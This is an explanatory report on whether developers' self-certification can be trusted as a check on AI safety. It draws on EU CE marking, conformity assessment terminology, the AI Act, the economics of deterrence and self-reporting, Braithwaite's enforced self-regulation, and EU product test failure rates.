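# How Reliable Is Developer Self-Certification as a Check on AI System Safety?

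## What developer self-certification is

Developer self-certification is a maker's formal statement that its product or conduct meets stated requirements, made without prior outside examination. It is also called self-declaration or first-party attestation. Many ordinary goods reach the European market this way. The manufacturer of an electric kettle, for example, decides whether the kettle satisfies the law, signs a document saying so and prints a mark on the base, and no outside check is required before sale. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now make comparable statements about the safety of their systems, sometimes because a law requires them to and sometimes by choice.

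Legislators like self-certification because it is quick, costs the state little and gives the work to the people who know the product best. But those people may certify an unsafe product because they want to sell it.

Standards bodies discourage the term "self-certification". Electropedia's *first-party attestation* (2018), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), marks it as deprecated because readers may confuse it with the work of certification bodies. People outside standards work still use the term.

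### Who does the checking

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC jointly maintain the field's vocabulary. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements, and classifies it by who carries it out.

- First-party assessment is the work of whoever provides the object, or of the organisation under assessment. A consultant whom the maker hires and controls still counts as first party.
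- Second-party assessment is the work of someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a purchaser or a consumer organisation.
- Third-party assessment is the work of a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest either.

ISO/IEC class regulators who enforce consumer protection law as second parties because they represent users. Policy writers more often use "third-party" for an examination by any body independent of the maker, including a public authority. This broader usage is more helpful for judging a maker's claims, because what matters there is whether anyone outside the firm has checked them.

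ISO/IEC define independence narrowly, as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and treat impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome, as a separate property. A laboratory can therefore be independent of a manufacturer and still have a reason to please it as a paying client.

The vocabulary also distinguishes the checking from the statement that follows it, which is called an "attestation." An attestation is a declaration if the maker issues it and a certification if a third party does. How much a firm declares, if anything, need not reflect how thoroughly it tested its product. Any legal force an attestation has comes from the law or contract that calls for it.

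### What the statement is about

A declaration can cover a product or a management process, and the two need different evidence. A product requirement might be that a kettle's casing never becomes electrically live, which a laboratory can check by testing a sample. A process requirement is that the firm has and follows certain procedures, such as reviewing designs, recording complaints, and having someone sign off before release. An auditor checks this by reading records and interviewing staff. A firm can pass such an audit and still sell a bad kettle, because the auditor examines only the procedures.

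A developer can also certify a factual claim. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. For example, "The company ran this test in March and the model scored 12%" can be verified, while "These safeguards will be adequate for the coming year" can at best be validated until the year is over.

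Standard-setters also treat these objects separately in practice. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft standard on how to design assessment schemes, has separate annexes for schemes based on management-system certification, validation and verification, product testing, and declaration. Statements about AI safety often combine them. One document may contain a description of how a company makes release decisions, test results, and a conclusion that the model is safe enough to sell. Evidence for one of these does little to support the others.

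### How CE marking works

The most developed system of self-certification is the EU's CE marking. A maker puts the letters "CE" on a product to declare that it meets the EU rules that apply to it. *CE marking*, an official EU guide for businesses, lists toys, drones, electrical equipment, machinery, protective equipment and medical appliances among the goods that need the mark. No central EU body grants permission to use it.

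The procedure starts with EU product legislation, for which the European Parliament and Council set the template in *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008). Under that template, a law should normally state "essential requirements" rather than technical detail, and word them precisely enough to bind manufacturers and allow an assessment against them. If several laws cover a product, the manufacturer must meet all of them.

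Technical detail comes from harmonised standards written by three recognised European organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI). Once the European Commission has cited such a standard, authorities presume that a product following it is lawful, which is known as a presumption of conformity. Using the standards is voluntary. According to the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guide, a manufacturer may choose another technical solution but must then explain in more detail how it satisfies the law. The presumption is only as reliable as the standard, and the 2008 decision allows member states and the Commission to object to a standard that does not entirely cover the legal requirements.

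Next, the manufacturer finds out which assessment procedure the law prescribes. The decision sets out procedures, called modules, that range from least to most stringent, and legislators are meant to choose among them in proportion to the risk. Module A, "internal production control", is the least stringent. The manufacturer compiles the technical documentation, controls production, affixes the mark and writes the declaration, with no outsider taking part. Module A1 adds supervised product testing.

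Manufacturers of higher-risk products cannot rely on their own assessment alone. The law requires them to use a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. According to the European Commission, the notified body in most cases verifies the manufacturer's quality management, the product's design and its compliance with the essential requirements. Alternatively, it examines a specimen and then checks whether the finished goods match it. The notified body issues a certificate of what it has verified, and its four-digit number appears beside the CE mark. A CE-marked product without this number has normally been assessed only by its manufacturer.

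In their 2008 decision, the European Parliament and Council justify leaving so much to the manufacturer on the grounds that its detailed knowledge of design and production makes it "best placed" to carry out the assessment. This argument does not address the manufacturer's incentives, which the decision leaves to later enforcement.

Whichever route applies, the manufacturer compiles a technical file. The European Union's *Preparing technical documentation* guide requires the file to contain a description of the product, an analysis of its risks, the places of design and manufacture, and the name of any notified body. The manufacturer then signs the EU declaration of conformity, which is legally binding and states that the manufacturer alone is responsible for the product's conformity. This applies even when a notified body has done much of the checking.

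The mark goes on the product only after that. *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (European Parliament and Council, 2008) allows only the manufacturer or its authorised representative to affix it, and attaches responsibility for the product's conformity to doing so. The mark applies to the product as it was when it entered the EU market, so the declaration may no longer hold if somebody modifies the product afterwards. The manufacturer must keep the declaration and the file up to date and retain them for at least ten years.

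Any outside check usually comes after the product has gone on sale. Public authorities carry out market surveillance, which means checking products that are already on sale or entering the market. For many product types, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires that some business established in the EU keep the declaration available to the authorities and make sure they can get the technical file on request. Officials check documents and, where appropriate, examine goods physically or send them to a laboratory. They choose what to check based on risk, considering known hazards, complaints and the firm's past record.

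The 2008 decision acknowledged that the mark has value only if states enforce the conditions for using it, but enforcement is limited. Ashton's *European product act*, a 2026 briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products per million EU inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. That is roughly 46,000 products for about 450 million inhabitants, in a year when 4.6 billion low-value parcels entered the Union. The Commission called market surveillance "insufficient". Customs checks on product compliance fell from 203 per million imports in 2022 to 82 in 2024 as the number of parcels grew. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (September 2026) described a draft law that would make online marketplaces liable, charge a surveillance fee and centralise enforcement.

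Buyers may not realise how much depends on the manufacturer. *Public consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules*, a summary of the Commission's plans by the consultancy Product Compliance Institute, reports that consumer organisations still worry that the public takes the CE mark for a sign of quality or certification. The same confusion led the IEC to reject the term "self-certification".

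### Where AI rules rely on the same device

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adopts much of this system. It applies to "providers", meaning those who develop an AI system or model and market it under their own name. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they have listed uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, or serve as safety components of regulated products. Providers of most high-risk systems may assess their own systems, under an internal control procedure much like Module A, and then declare conformity. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, make looser statements of the same kind. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its system card, usually published when a model is released, describes the tests, risks and safeguards. Unlike a kettle maker,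 a frontier developer has often written a good part of the requirements it says it meets.

Reliance on the developer's own assessment is common well beyond the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI, in sixteen of the jurisdictions. Ninety of these provisions, about two-thirds, provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. The two groups overlap because some instruments offer a choice.

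Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. Two of those six, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework act, require the company that built a model to evaluate it. Even the EU's rule does not require a third party. Independent checking, where it appears, tends to come from older regimes such as financial supervision and data protection. Schwab and colleagues also found that most provisions calling for safety tests name the test but don't define what counts as failing it, so a developer's declaration that it passed can hardly be false.

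The survey behind these counts dates from August 2026 and leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. It counts a voluntary guideline the same as a statute, and one government that issues many provisions can raise the total. New South Wales, for example, accounts for thirteen of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions. Self-assessment is also a wider category than self-certification, because a firm may have to assess its system without issuing a formal statement. The two-thirds figure therefore describes how rule-makers assign the checking, not how many AI systems go unexamined.

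### What it means for a declaration to be reliable

The reliability of self-certification can mean how often developers' declarations are true or how much having to make them changes developers' conduct.

Let *p* be the share of declared products that meet a requirement, and *q* the share that would have met it without a duty to declare. The reliability of a declaration is *p*, and the effect of the duty, in its simplest form, is *p* − *q*. Suppose that 95 of every 100 declared kettles are electrically safe, but 94 would have been safe anyway. A buyer can trust the declaration, but the duty has made only one more kettle in 100 safe. Now suppose that only 70 in 100 are safe, but without the duty the figure would have been 40. A buyer would be unwise to trust that declaration, but the duty is worth keeping because it makes 30 more kettles in every 100 safe.

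Measuring *p* means testing declared products, ideally ones picked at random. Market surveillance officers instead target products they expect to have problems, so the non-compliance rate they report (the share of checked products that fail a requirement) will usually exceed the rate in the market as a whole. The rate also depends on which requirements are counted. EU law treats a product as non-compliant if it fails any requirement, whether the fault is a missing postal address or an electrically live casing. Measuring *q* is harder, since nobody can observe the same market with and without the duty to declare. Researchers have to compare similar firms under different rules, or the same firms before and after a rule change. A pass rate also captures only part of a firm's conduct, since the duty may lead a firm to run tests it would otherwise have skipped or fix a fault it would have left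 alone.

A declaration can be false for three reasons. The maker may be lying, signing even though it knows that the product fails or that nobody ran the test. It may be careless, for instance by reusing a test report for last year's model without checking what has changed. Or it may make an honest error, doing what a competent firm would do but still getting the wrong answer because the test method misses the fault or a supplier switched materials without telling anyone. Some cases fall between lying and carelessness, such as when a manager avoids commissioning a test for fear of the result.

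Lying, carelessness and honest error call for different remedies. The prospect of detection and a heavy fine should discourage lying and reduce carelessness. Having to compile a technical file may also reduce carelessness, because somebody has to find the test report to file it. Neither does much about honest error, which calls for better tests. An outside examiner helps prevent honest error only by bringing a different method or more skill, since a notified body that runs the same inadequate test will make the same mistake. A failed laboratory test establishes only that the declaration was false. To learn why, an investigator has to find out what the maker knew when it signed, and that evidence is usually in the maker's own files.

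## When theory says a firm's own declaration can be trusted

A buyer who reads a declaration of conformity cannot see the technical file behind it, let alone what the maker knew when it signed. But the buyer can ask how often makers of bad products also sign declarations, and what they stand to lose by signing. Economists and criminologists have worked out fairly precise answers, although most of them were writing about law enforcement in general.

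### What a declaration tells a buyer

Suppose that 70% of kettle models meet a safety requirement, and that makers declare all of these compliant, along with 90% of the models that don't meet it. Out of every 100 models, 97 are then declared compliant and 70 actually comply, so a declared model has about a 72% chance of complying. The declaration adds little to knowing that 70% of all models comply. If makers falsely declared only 20% of the noncompliant models, 70 of the 76 declared models would comply, and the chance would rise to 92%.

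More generally, let *c* be the share of products that comply and *f* the share of non-compliant products that makers declare compliant anyway. If makers declare every compliant product, the reliability of a declaration, *p*, is:

*p* = *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

When *f* is 1, *p* equals *c*, and the buyer learns nothing from the declaration beyond the market average. CE marking pushes *f* towards 1 because a maker that will not sign cannot legally sell. A marked product can still be likely to comply if most makers comply for other reasons.

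The effect on buyers also depends on why false declarations become rarer. In the example, the number of falsely declared models fell from 27 to 6. If the makers of the other 21 withdrew them, 92% of declared models would comply, as already calculated. If the makers repaired them instead, 91 of 97 declared models would comply, or about 94%, and buyers would have as many kettles to choose from as before.

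### When a false declaration pays

The usual economic account of why people obey rules starts from a simple comparison. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, assume that a person breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the probability of detection multiplied by the fine. By the same reasoning, a firm gains from a false declaration when

saving > detection probability × penalty.

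Suppose making a kettle safe would cost its manufacturer 200,000 euros, the fine for a false declaration is 1 million euros, and 2% of false declarations lead to a fine. The expected penalty is 20,000 euros, a tenth of what the manufacturer saves by leaving the kettle unsafe. To deter the manufacturer, at least 20% of false declarations would have to lead to a fine.

"Detection" here covers everything that has to happen before the firm pays. If an authority checks 10% of models, finds the fault in half of the bad ones it checks, and fines 40% of the makers it catches, the overall probability that the maker of a bad model is fined is 2%. With the same tests and the same rate of fining, the authority would have to check every model on the market to raise that probability to 20%.

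Carelessness is even harder to deter. If a manufacturer thinks its kettle has a one-in-ten chance of failing a test it has not run, its expected penalty for signing anyway is only 2,000 euros. On this calculation, it will skip any test that costs more.

Raising the fine looks cheaper than hiring inspectors, but a higher fine adds no deterrence once it exceeds what the firm can pay. Polinsky and Shavell show that, with detection fixed, the best fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. A false declaration that does 300,000 euros of harm and has a 2% chance of discovery would therefore require a fine of 15 million euros. If the firm has assets of only 3 million euros, its expected penalty is at most 60,000 euros, and a false declaration that earns it more than that still pays. Polinsky and Shavell also note that severe sanctions may make juries less willing to convict and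 lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection. In their model, prison is worth adding only once the fine is as high as the offender can pay. This is one argument for holding the person who signs personally liable when the company has few assets.

Under strict liability, an authority penalises every false declaration, so it does not have to prove what the maker knew. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a fault-based rule requires more information, because the state must also work out whether the offender behaved reasonably. The drawback of strict liability is that it will sometimes penalise makers who took every sensible precaution.

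### Rewarding firms that admit a fault

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to this model. An offender can report the violation and pay a guaranteed penalty, or stay silent and risk a larger one. Offenders who care only about expected cost will report if the penalty for reporting is no more than the detection probability multiplied by the penalty for an unreported violation. For the kettle manufacturer the limit is 20,000 euros, so an offer to halve the 1 million euro fine would not persuade such firms to come forward.

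A penalty of 20,000 euros leaves deterrence unchanged, because the manufacturer expected to lose that amount anyway, but self-reporting makes enforcement cheaper. Suppose an authority examines 2% of 1,000 makers, which is 20 examinations. If 300 offenders report themselves, it can examine 2% of the remaining 700, which is 14. Early reports can also limit the damage, for example when a company discloses a toxic spill in time for a clean-up.

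In this model, a maker that stays silent is in effect declaring that it complies. Once the certain penalty for confessing is low enough, every offender confesses and these declarations become perfectly reliable, though as many firms break the rule as before. Lowering that penalty therefore gives buyers and regulators better information, but reducing violations still requires a higher chance of detection or a higher penalty for those caught.

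Not all firms report their violations, and Kaplow and Shavell give three explanations. The discount for reporting may be too small, which they think is common. Some firms underestimate the risk of being caught or don't know they have broken a rule, as when a company is unaware that a chemical it uses is regulated. Others know that their violation is unusually hard to detect. The savings from self-reporting also shrink if reports are expensive to process, and they may disappear where one officer can watch everybody at once, as police do at a roadside.

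### When firms disclose without being told to

A firm's admission of a violation is believable partly because it goes against the firm's immediate interest, but a firm wants its declaration of compliance to be believed whether or not it is true. Economists nevertheless have a standard argument that firms will volunteer honest information about quality if others can verify it.

Suppose four makers sell kettles that fail at rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. Buyers know the four rates but not which maker has which, so they expect a 2.5% failure rate from each. The best maker publishes its test results to show that its kettles are better than average. Buyers now expect 3% from the other three, so the maker with the 2% rate publishes too. The maker with the 3% rate then does the same, so that buyers don't group it with the worst. Only the worst maker has nothing to gain from publishing, and buyers can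 work out its rate from its silence.

Each step depends on buyers being able to catch a false claim. If they can't, all four makers will say 1% and buyers will learn nothing. A published test result with a stated method meets this requirement because a rival or a consumer group can repeat the test, but a statement that the company takes safety seriously can't be checked this way.

The argument also assumes that everyone knows the makers have run the tests. If a silent maker might not have tested, buyers cannot take its silence as a sign of bad results, and a maker that fears the result has a reason not to test. A duty to test, or at least to say whether one has tested, removes that excuse for silence.

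### Enforced self-regulation

Penalties and disclosure both require someone to find out the truth, and the people best placed to do so often work for the firm. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the criminologist Braithwaite (1982) proposed a way to use these employees, drawing on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies.

At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for over a week each time. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. Company inspectors could also do things that officials could not. One quality manager planted weak samples to see whether laboratory staff would report them, because he suspected they would assume an error and record the samples as full strength.

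Being able to find violations does not make a company willing to fix them. Braithwaite thought that voluntary self-regulation would stop violations that cost the company money, and some that cost it nothing, but that management would commonly ignore advice that was expensive to follow. His scheme is meant to make such advice hard to ignore:

1. The government requires each company to write rules suited to its own operations.
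2. A regulatory agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak. The legislature sets minimum standards that the rules must meet, and outside groups can comment on drafts.
3. An independent compliance group inside the company monitors whether staff follow the rules and recommends discipline for those who don't.
4. If management overrules the group, the compliance director must tell the agency. A director who fails to do so commits a crime.
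5. Government inspectors audit the compliance group and carry out some spot checks of their own. Breaking the company's approved rules is an offence.

Braithwaite suggested that the compliance director might also sign a quarterly declaration that the company had corrected or reported every violation the group had found. This form of self-certification is more demanding than the EU's. The signatory would know the facts first-hand, have no sales target, and face prosecution for leaving something out. The EU's Module A does not require the people who check the product to be independent of those who sell it.

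A duty to report makes it riskier for management to ignore a compliance group's warning. Braithwaite's example is Kepone, a pesticide that earned its maker about $600,000 a year but cost Allied Chemical almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and clean-up after it polluted the James River. He had little doubt that top managers would have acted if a compliance group had warned them and threatened to go to the regulator. That is a guess, though he did learn from interviews that the chief executive had not known what Kepone was until the scandal broke.

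If the company follows its compliance group's advice, it may keep the group's routine reports secret. Braithwaite borrowed part of this idea from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires drug-testing laboratories to have internal quality assurance units but does not normally ask for their findings. Industry had persuaded the agency that the units would write less frankly if officials read their reports. But this secrecy also means that regulators do not see violations the company has quietly corrected.

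Company-specific rules can also reduce the temptation to cheat. Braithwaite cites a model by economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser in which stricter standards improve the performance of firms that comply. But stricter standards also raise compliance costs while hardly changing the expected penalty, so more firms risk the penalty. Beyond some point, a stricter uniform standard makes overall performance worse. That point differs between an old factory and a new one, so a regulator that approves rules firm by firm can set stricter rules for firms that can comply cheaply.

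Parts of the scheme already existed in 1982. American mine operators wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, the government approved the plans, and courts punished breaches. After a roof fall killed a miner, one official of the Vanhoose Coal Company received sixty days in prison for ignoring an approved plan. But Braithwaite knew of no industry where the state both enforced company-written rules and supervised the company's own enforcement of them, so he had no record of how the whole scheme performed. A later chapter in *Regulatory Theory* credits his article with recognising what businesses could contribute while keeping the state central to setting norms, monitoring and enforcement.

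### The enforcement pyramid

A decade later, *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) fitted this scheme into a wider theory of how regulators should treat firms whose motives they do not know. Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes suggested that firms care about more than money, contrary to what the deterrence calculation assumes. Managers often agreed to expensive improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Treating such managers as criminals would offend them and make them less willing to regulate themselves, but relying on persuasion alone would let cynical ones break the rules unpunished.

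Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend that regulators cooperate first, get tougher if the firm cheats, and forgive it when it reforms. They picture the sanctions as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the wide base, where inspectors try to persuade firms to comply. Above that come a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the firm's licence and finally its permanent loss. A second pyramid, for whole industries, rises from self-regulation through enforced self-regulation to detailed government rules, first with discretionary and then with automatic punishment.

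The base of the enforcement pyramid works only if firms believe the regulator will impose the penalties at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite quote an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience at the US wartime price-control office, that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. These figures are one official's impressions of one wartime programme, but they illustrate how penalising very few firms can affect how most of them behave.

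A sanction can be too severe to be credible. A broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a station off the air can hardly use it over a minor breach, and the station knows this. In the deterrence condition, a penalty that nobody will impose has a probability of zero, however large it is. The regulator therefore needs intermediate sanctions that it could plausibly use right away. It also needs to penalise delay, since a firm that can bargain for years without worsening its position will often find bargaining cheaper than complying.

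Ayres and Braithwaite had only suggestive evidence that big threats permit gentle regulation. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group with enormous powers that they hardly ever used, such as the power to shut down an oil rig or revoke a broadcaster's licence. The data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals, so they may have held back because firms already feared them or because they were timid.

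The theory also assumes that the regulator and the firm will deal with each other repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion will fail with a profit-seeking firm in a one-off encounter, such as a foreign trader passing through customs once. For firms that the regulator will deal with again, permission to self-certify could be one level of the pyramid. A manufacturer caught making false declarations would have to pay for third-party assessment until it had earned back the right to self-certify.

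### Objections and replies

Ayres and Braithwaite accept that regulators who cooperate closely with firms may end up serving them, which political scientists call capture. To counter this, they would give public interest groups a formal role, letting them comment on a company's proposed rules and, where feasible, sit on its inspection group. Mine officials had told Braithwaite that protests by local miners sometimes forced the agency to withdraw its approval of a roof plan. But miners know the roof and have to work under it, and the public may be much less able to judge a company's rules on a technical subject it never encounters. Braithwaite would allow no local bargaining over some hazards, and he wanted a national, non-negotiable limit on coal dust.

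Companies may also write loopholes into their own rules. Braithwaite admits he has no satisfactory answer to this, since company lawyers will study the text more closely than any official. He suspects short, specific rules are no easier to evade than the complicated general ones they replace, but he says only evidence can settle this.

Braithwaite also admits that management can put pressure on a compliance group even when the group reports directly to the chief executive or a board committee and its own superiors control promotions and bonuses. Management can still cut its travel, move it to worse offices and reshuffle its staff. But he had seen compliance groups in drug companies win arguments against executives who put profit first, and he points out that miners who inspect coal mines before each shift regularly write down serious violations. He concedes that these examiners undoubtedly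 leave some things out. Executives who agree to interviews with a criminologist may also run better compliance groups than those who refuse.

Another worry is that a firm will produce the paperwork and carry on as before. Such box-ticking is a particular danger under management-based regulation, which requires a firm to analyse its own hazards and then write and follow a plan for controlling them. Supporters reply that planning makes managers look for dangers that no general rule would cover. For instance, roof falls were the leading cause of fatal accidents in American mines, and the right kind of roof support varies from mine to mine.

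Some of Braithwaite's own evidence supports the critics. He reports that about 90% of the dust-control plans that mines submitted were questionnaires supplied by the agency and filled in by the company. He cites this as proof that approving plans need not take much of an agency's time, but it also suggests that many operators were doing little planning. Rules on oil spills required companies to have an engineer certify their prevention plans, but the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only after a spill, so it could miss a poor plan until then. The best answer to box-ticking is to test whether the procedures work, by planting faults as the drug company's quality manager did or by checking how often the compliance group has disciplined anyone.

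Weak regulators are a more awkward problem, because their weakness is one of the main arguments for self-regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite report that US inspectors monitored only 1% or 2% of safety-related activities at nuclear plants each year. Braithwaite wants agencies to spend less on inspecting operations and more on auditing compliance groups, and to concentrate on firms with poor records. He also wants them to stop discouraging firms from being honest. In 1979 the drug company SmithKline found contaminants in two of its nasal sprays and recalled 1.2 million bottles. According to its executives, the FDA then issued a press release that gave the impression it had found the problem itself.

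Reallocating resources only helps an agency that has resources to reallocate. An agency that cannot afford inspectors may also be unable to judge a company's rules or take a large firm to court. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that governments short of money may choose self-regulation even when it costs society more than public inspection, because the cost does not appear in the government's budget. A shortage of officials' time does the most harm in unusual cases. Braithwaite thought routine approval was fine for a flight from New York to London, but he partly blamed a lack of special scrutiny for the crash of an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight in Antarctica with 257 people on board.

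Finally, some firms cannot assess themselves because they are too small to support an independent compliance group. Braithwaite would keep direct government inspection for these firms. Ayres and Braithwaite add that such firms could adopt standard rules instead of writing their own. They also prefer government inspectors where good practice needs to spread, as among nursing homes, because an inspector who visits many firms can pass on what the best ones do.

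Even a large, honest company may be unable to tell whether its product is safe, because nobody has a reliable test. The EU argues that the manufacturer is "best placed" to assess conformity, but that means only that it knows more than others, and it may still know too little.

### The conditions for trust

These arguments lead to a set of predictions that researchers can check against experiments and inspection records. Self-certification should work best when:

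- The requirement is specific enough that a declaration can be false.
- A competent firm can find out whether it complies, using a test that detects the faults that matter.
- An outsider can check the claim later at reasonable cost, from the product itself or from records the firm must keep.
- The saving from a false declaration is smaller than the expected penalty, counting lost sales and reputation as well as fines.
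- The firm has enough assets to pay for the harm it might do, or somebody within it is personally liable.
- The regulator can respond in steps, has shown that it will use its severest sanction, and expects to deal with the firm again.
- The people who check the product do not answer to the people who sell it, and have a duty to report being overruled.
- Admitting a fault costs the firm less than hiding it.

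A manufacturer meets most of these conditions if it has sold kettles under the same brand for decades and tests them by a published method that any laboratory can repeat. A seller that ships one batch through an online marketplace and then changes its name meets very few, even though its kettles carry the same mark.

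## How often self-declared products fail when tested

European authorities and trade bodies have recently tested thousands of consumer products, most of which reached buyers on the maker's word alone. They report failure rates from 18% to 96%. The range is wide largely because the testers picked different products and counted different faults, so none of the rates can be taken directly as the share of makers' declarations that are false.

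### Goods from online marketplaces

Customs and market surveillance authorities across the EU made the largest of these checks between April and June 2025, examining 20,000 toys and small electronic devices that sellers outside the EU were posting directly to consumers. More than half broke EU product rules (55%, according to Ashton). Officials concentrated on the four marketplaces that account for over 90% of small parcels entering the EU. *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages* (Stieffatre, 2026) lists these as Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon.

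In the same exercise, 84% of the products tested in a laboratory were dangerous. The European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026) applies this figure only to a selection of the 20,000 items checked and does not give the size of that selection. If laboratories tested 500 items, they found 420 dangerous ones, or 2.1% of everything officials checked. If they tested 2,000, they found 1,680, or 8.4%. The true share of dangerous items among the 20,000 was probably higher than either percentage, since some untested items must have been dangerous too. But it was well below 84% if officials sent the most suspicious goods to the laboratory.

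Officials had reason to expect high failure rates, because the European Commission had promised in its *Questions and answers on the E commerce Communication* (2025) that the checks would focus on products with significant safety hazards and a risk of non-compliance.

A second round ran from October to December 2025, again focused mainly on the four big marketplaces. EU Reporter's *Protein powder, sunglasses, moisturiser* (2026), which reprints the Commission's announcement, says the round covered 11,338 items. Of nearly 6,000 cosmetics, 65% broke EU rules, as did 60% of just over 2,000 pieces of protective equipment. The remaining items were food supplements. The faults included missing labels, missing documents and banned ingredients.

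Only part of this second round concerns self-certification under the CE system. Cosmetics and food supplements do not carry the CE mark. Protective equipment does, but while makers can legally certify sunglasses themselves, they need a notified body for bicycle helmets and life vests. The 60% rate combines the officials' checks of all three.

France's consumer protection authority, the DGCCRF, bought more than 600 products from seven foreign platforms in 2025. Van Campenhout (2026) reports for Reuters that three-quarters of them broke EU rules and that 46% of the total were also dangerous. The authority said it had tested high-risk categories and warned against extrapolating the results to everything the platforms sell.

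The highest failure rate comes from Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association of toy makers whose members compete with the sellers it tested. For *The online toy safety gap* (2025), it bought 70 unbranded or unknown-brand toys from non-EU sellers on seven platforms. An independent laboratory found that 96% were non-compliant and 86% had serious safety problems, such as small parts that could choke a child. But the association had deliberately included toys that looked identical to ones it had flagged the year before, and toys that matched products on Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous goods. The results are therefore a poor estimate of how many toys are unsafe, though choosing toys this way is a good test of whether platforms keep known hazards off their sites.

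### Goods from ordinary shops

Cheap electronics offer a useful comparison because authorities bought them online and in shops. The European Commission's *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances* describes a joint test of 173 devices, costing 10 euros on average, including torches, fans, smart watches, toasters and hair dryers. Authorities from thirteen countries chose the products, and a laboratory measured lead, cadmium, plasticisers and other substances that EU law restricts in electrical goods.

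Half the devices exceeded a limit. The usual causes were lead or cadmium in the solder and plasticisers in the soft plastic around cables. Devices from online sellers failed more often (49 of 69, or 71%) than devices from shops (37 of 104, or 36%).

More expensive products can also fail often. The European Commission (2026) reported a similar joint test of 88 radio toys, including radio-controlled vehicles and walkie-talkies, with an average price of 40 euros. Seventy-one (81%) failed on radio performance or markings. The typical radio fault was a signal that was too strong or outside its permitted band, which can disrupt other devices.

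The TIC Council, the trade association of testing, inspection and certification companies, ran the test most relevant to self-certification. *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), an article by the Norwegian certification company Nemko, describes the method. In 2022 the Council took 120 electrical products at random from retailers' shelves in seven EU countries, including both well-known and little-known brands. Every product carried the CE mark, and none showed any sign of third-party assessment. A laboratory independent of the Council then tested them against the safety clauses of harmonised standards, including those on overheating, double insulation, abnormal operation and warnings.

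Eighty-five of the 120 products (71%) failed. The study classed 28 of the 120 (23%) as dangerous, meaning the fault could put someone in hospital, cause permanent injury, damage property or start a fire.

The Council had run similar tests between 2012 and 2017. *Consumer Goods in the EU*, a summary by the British testing association BMTA, compares the 2022 results with those of 2012. The total failure rate rose by 15 percentage points, which implies a rate of about 56% in 2012, and the rate of dangerous failures rose from 17% to 23%. The increase in dangerous failures could be due to chance, because with 120 products the margin of error on the 23% figure is nearly 8 points either way, even if the sample was random.

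| Test | How testers chose the products | Number tested | Requirement | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU customs action, spring 2025 (Ashton) | Toys and small electronics from four marketplaces, targeted by risk | 20,000 | EU product rules, including paperwork | 55% |
| Laboratory part of that action (European Commission) | A selection of the above | Not published | Safety | 84% dangerous |
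| EU customs action, autumn 2025 (EU Reporter) | Cosmetics, mainly from four marketplaces | Nearly 6,000 | EU product rules, including paperwork | 65% |
| EU customs action, autumn 2025 (EU Reporter) | Protective equipment, mainly from four marketplaces | Over 2,000 | EU product rules, including paperwork | 60% |
| French marketplace tests, 2025 (Van Campenhout) | High-risk categories from seven platforms | Over 600 | EU product rules | 75%; 46% dangerous |
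| Toy makers' test, 2025 (Toy Industries of Europe) | Unbranded toys from seven platforms, some matching known hazards | 70 | EU toy safety rules | 96%; 86% seriously unsafe |
| Cheap electronics (European Commission) | Low-priced devices from shops and websites | 173 | Hazardous substances and markings | 53% |
| Radio toys (European Commission) | Toys from thirteen countries | 88 | Radio performance and markings | 81% |
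| Self-declared electrical goods, 2022 (Nemko) | Random choice from shop shelves in seven countries | 120 | Safety clauses of harmonised standards | 71%; 23% dangerous |

### Missing labels and dangerous faults

A high failure rate need not mean that many products are dangerous, because a missing label is enough to make a product non-compliant. *Europe-wide customs inspection campaign on toy imports from third countries*, from Austria's consumer health office (BAVG), reports that 78% of the toys in 69 orders failed in the country's part of the spring 2025 customs action. The main reason was faulty labelling, including missing CE marks, inadequate warnings and text in the wrong language.

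An earlier French test measured non-compliance and danger separately. Around 2020, the DGCCRF analysed 57 products it already suspected, all from online marketplaces. Among the toys, 78% were non-compliant but only two were dangerous. All fifteen power adapters were non-compliant, and fourteen of them were dangerous. Judged by non-compliance alone, the toys would have seemed nearly as bad as the adapters.

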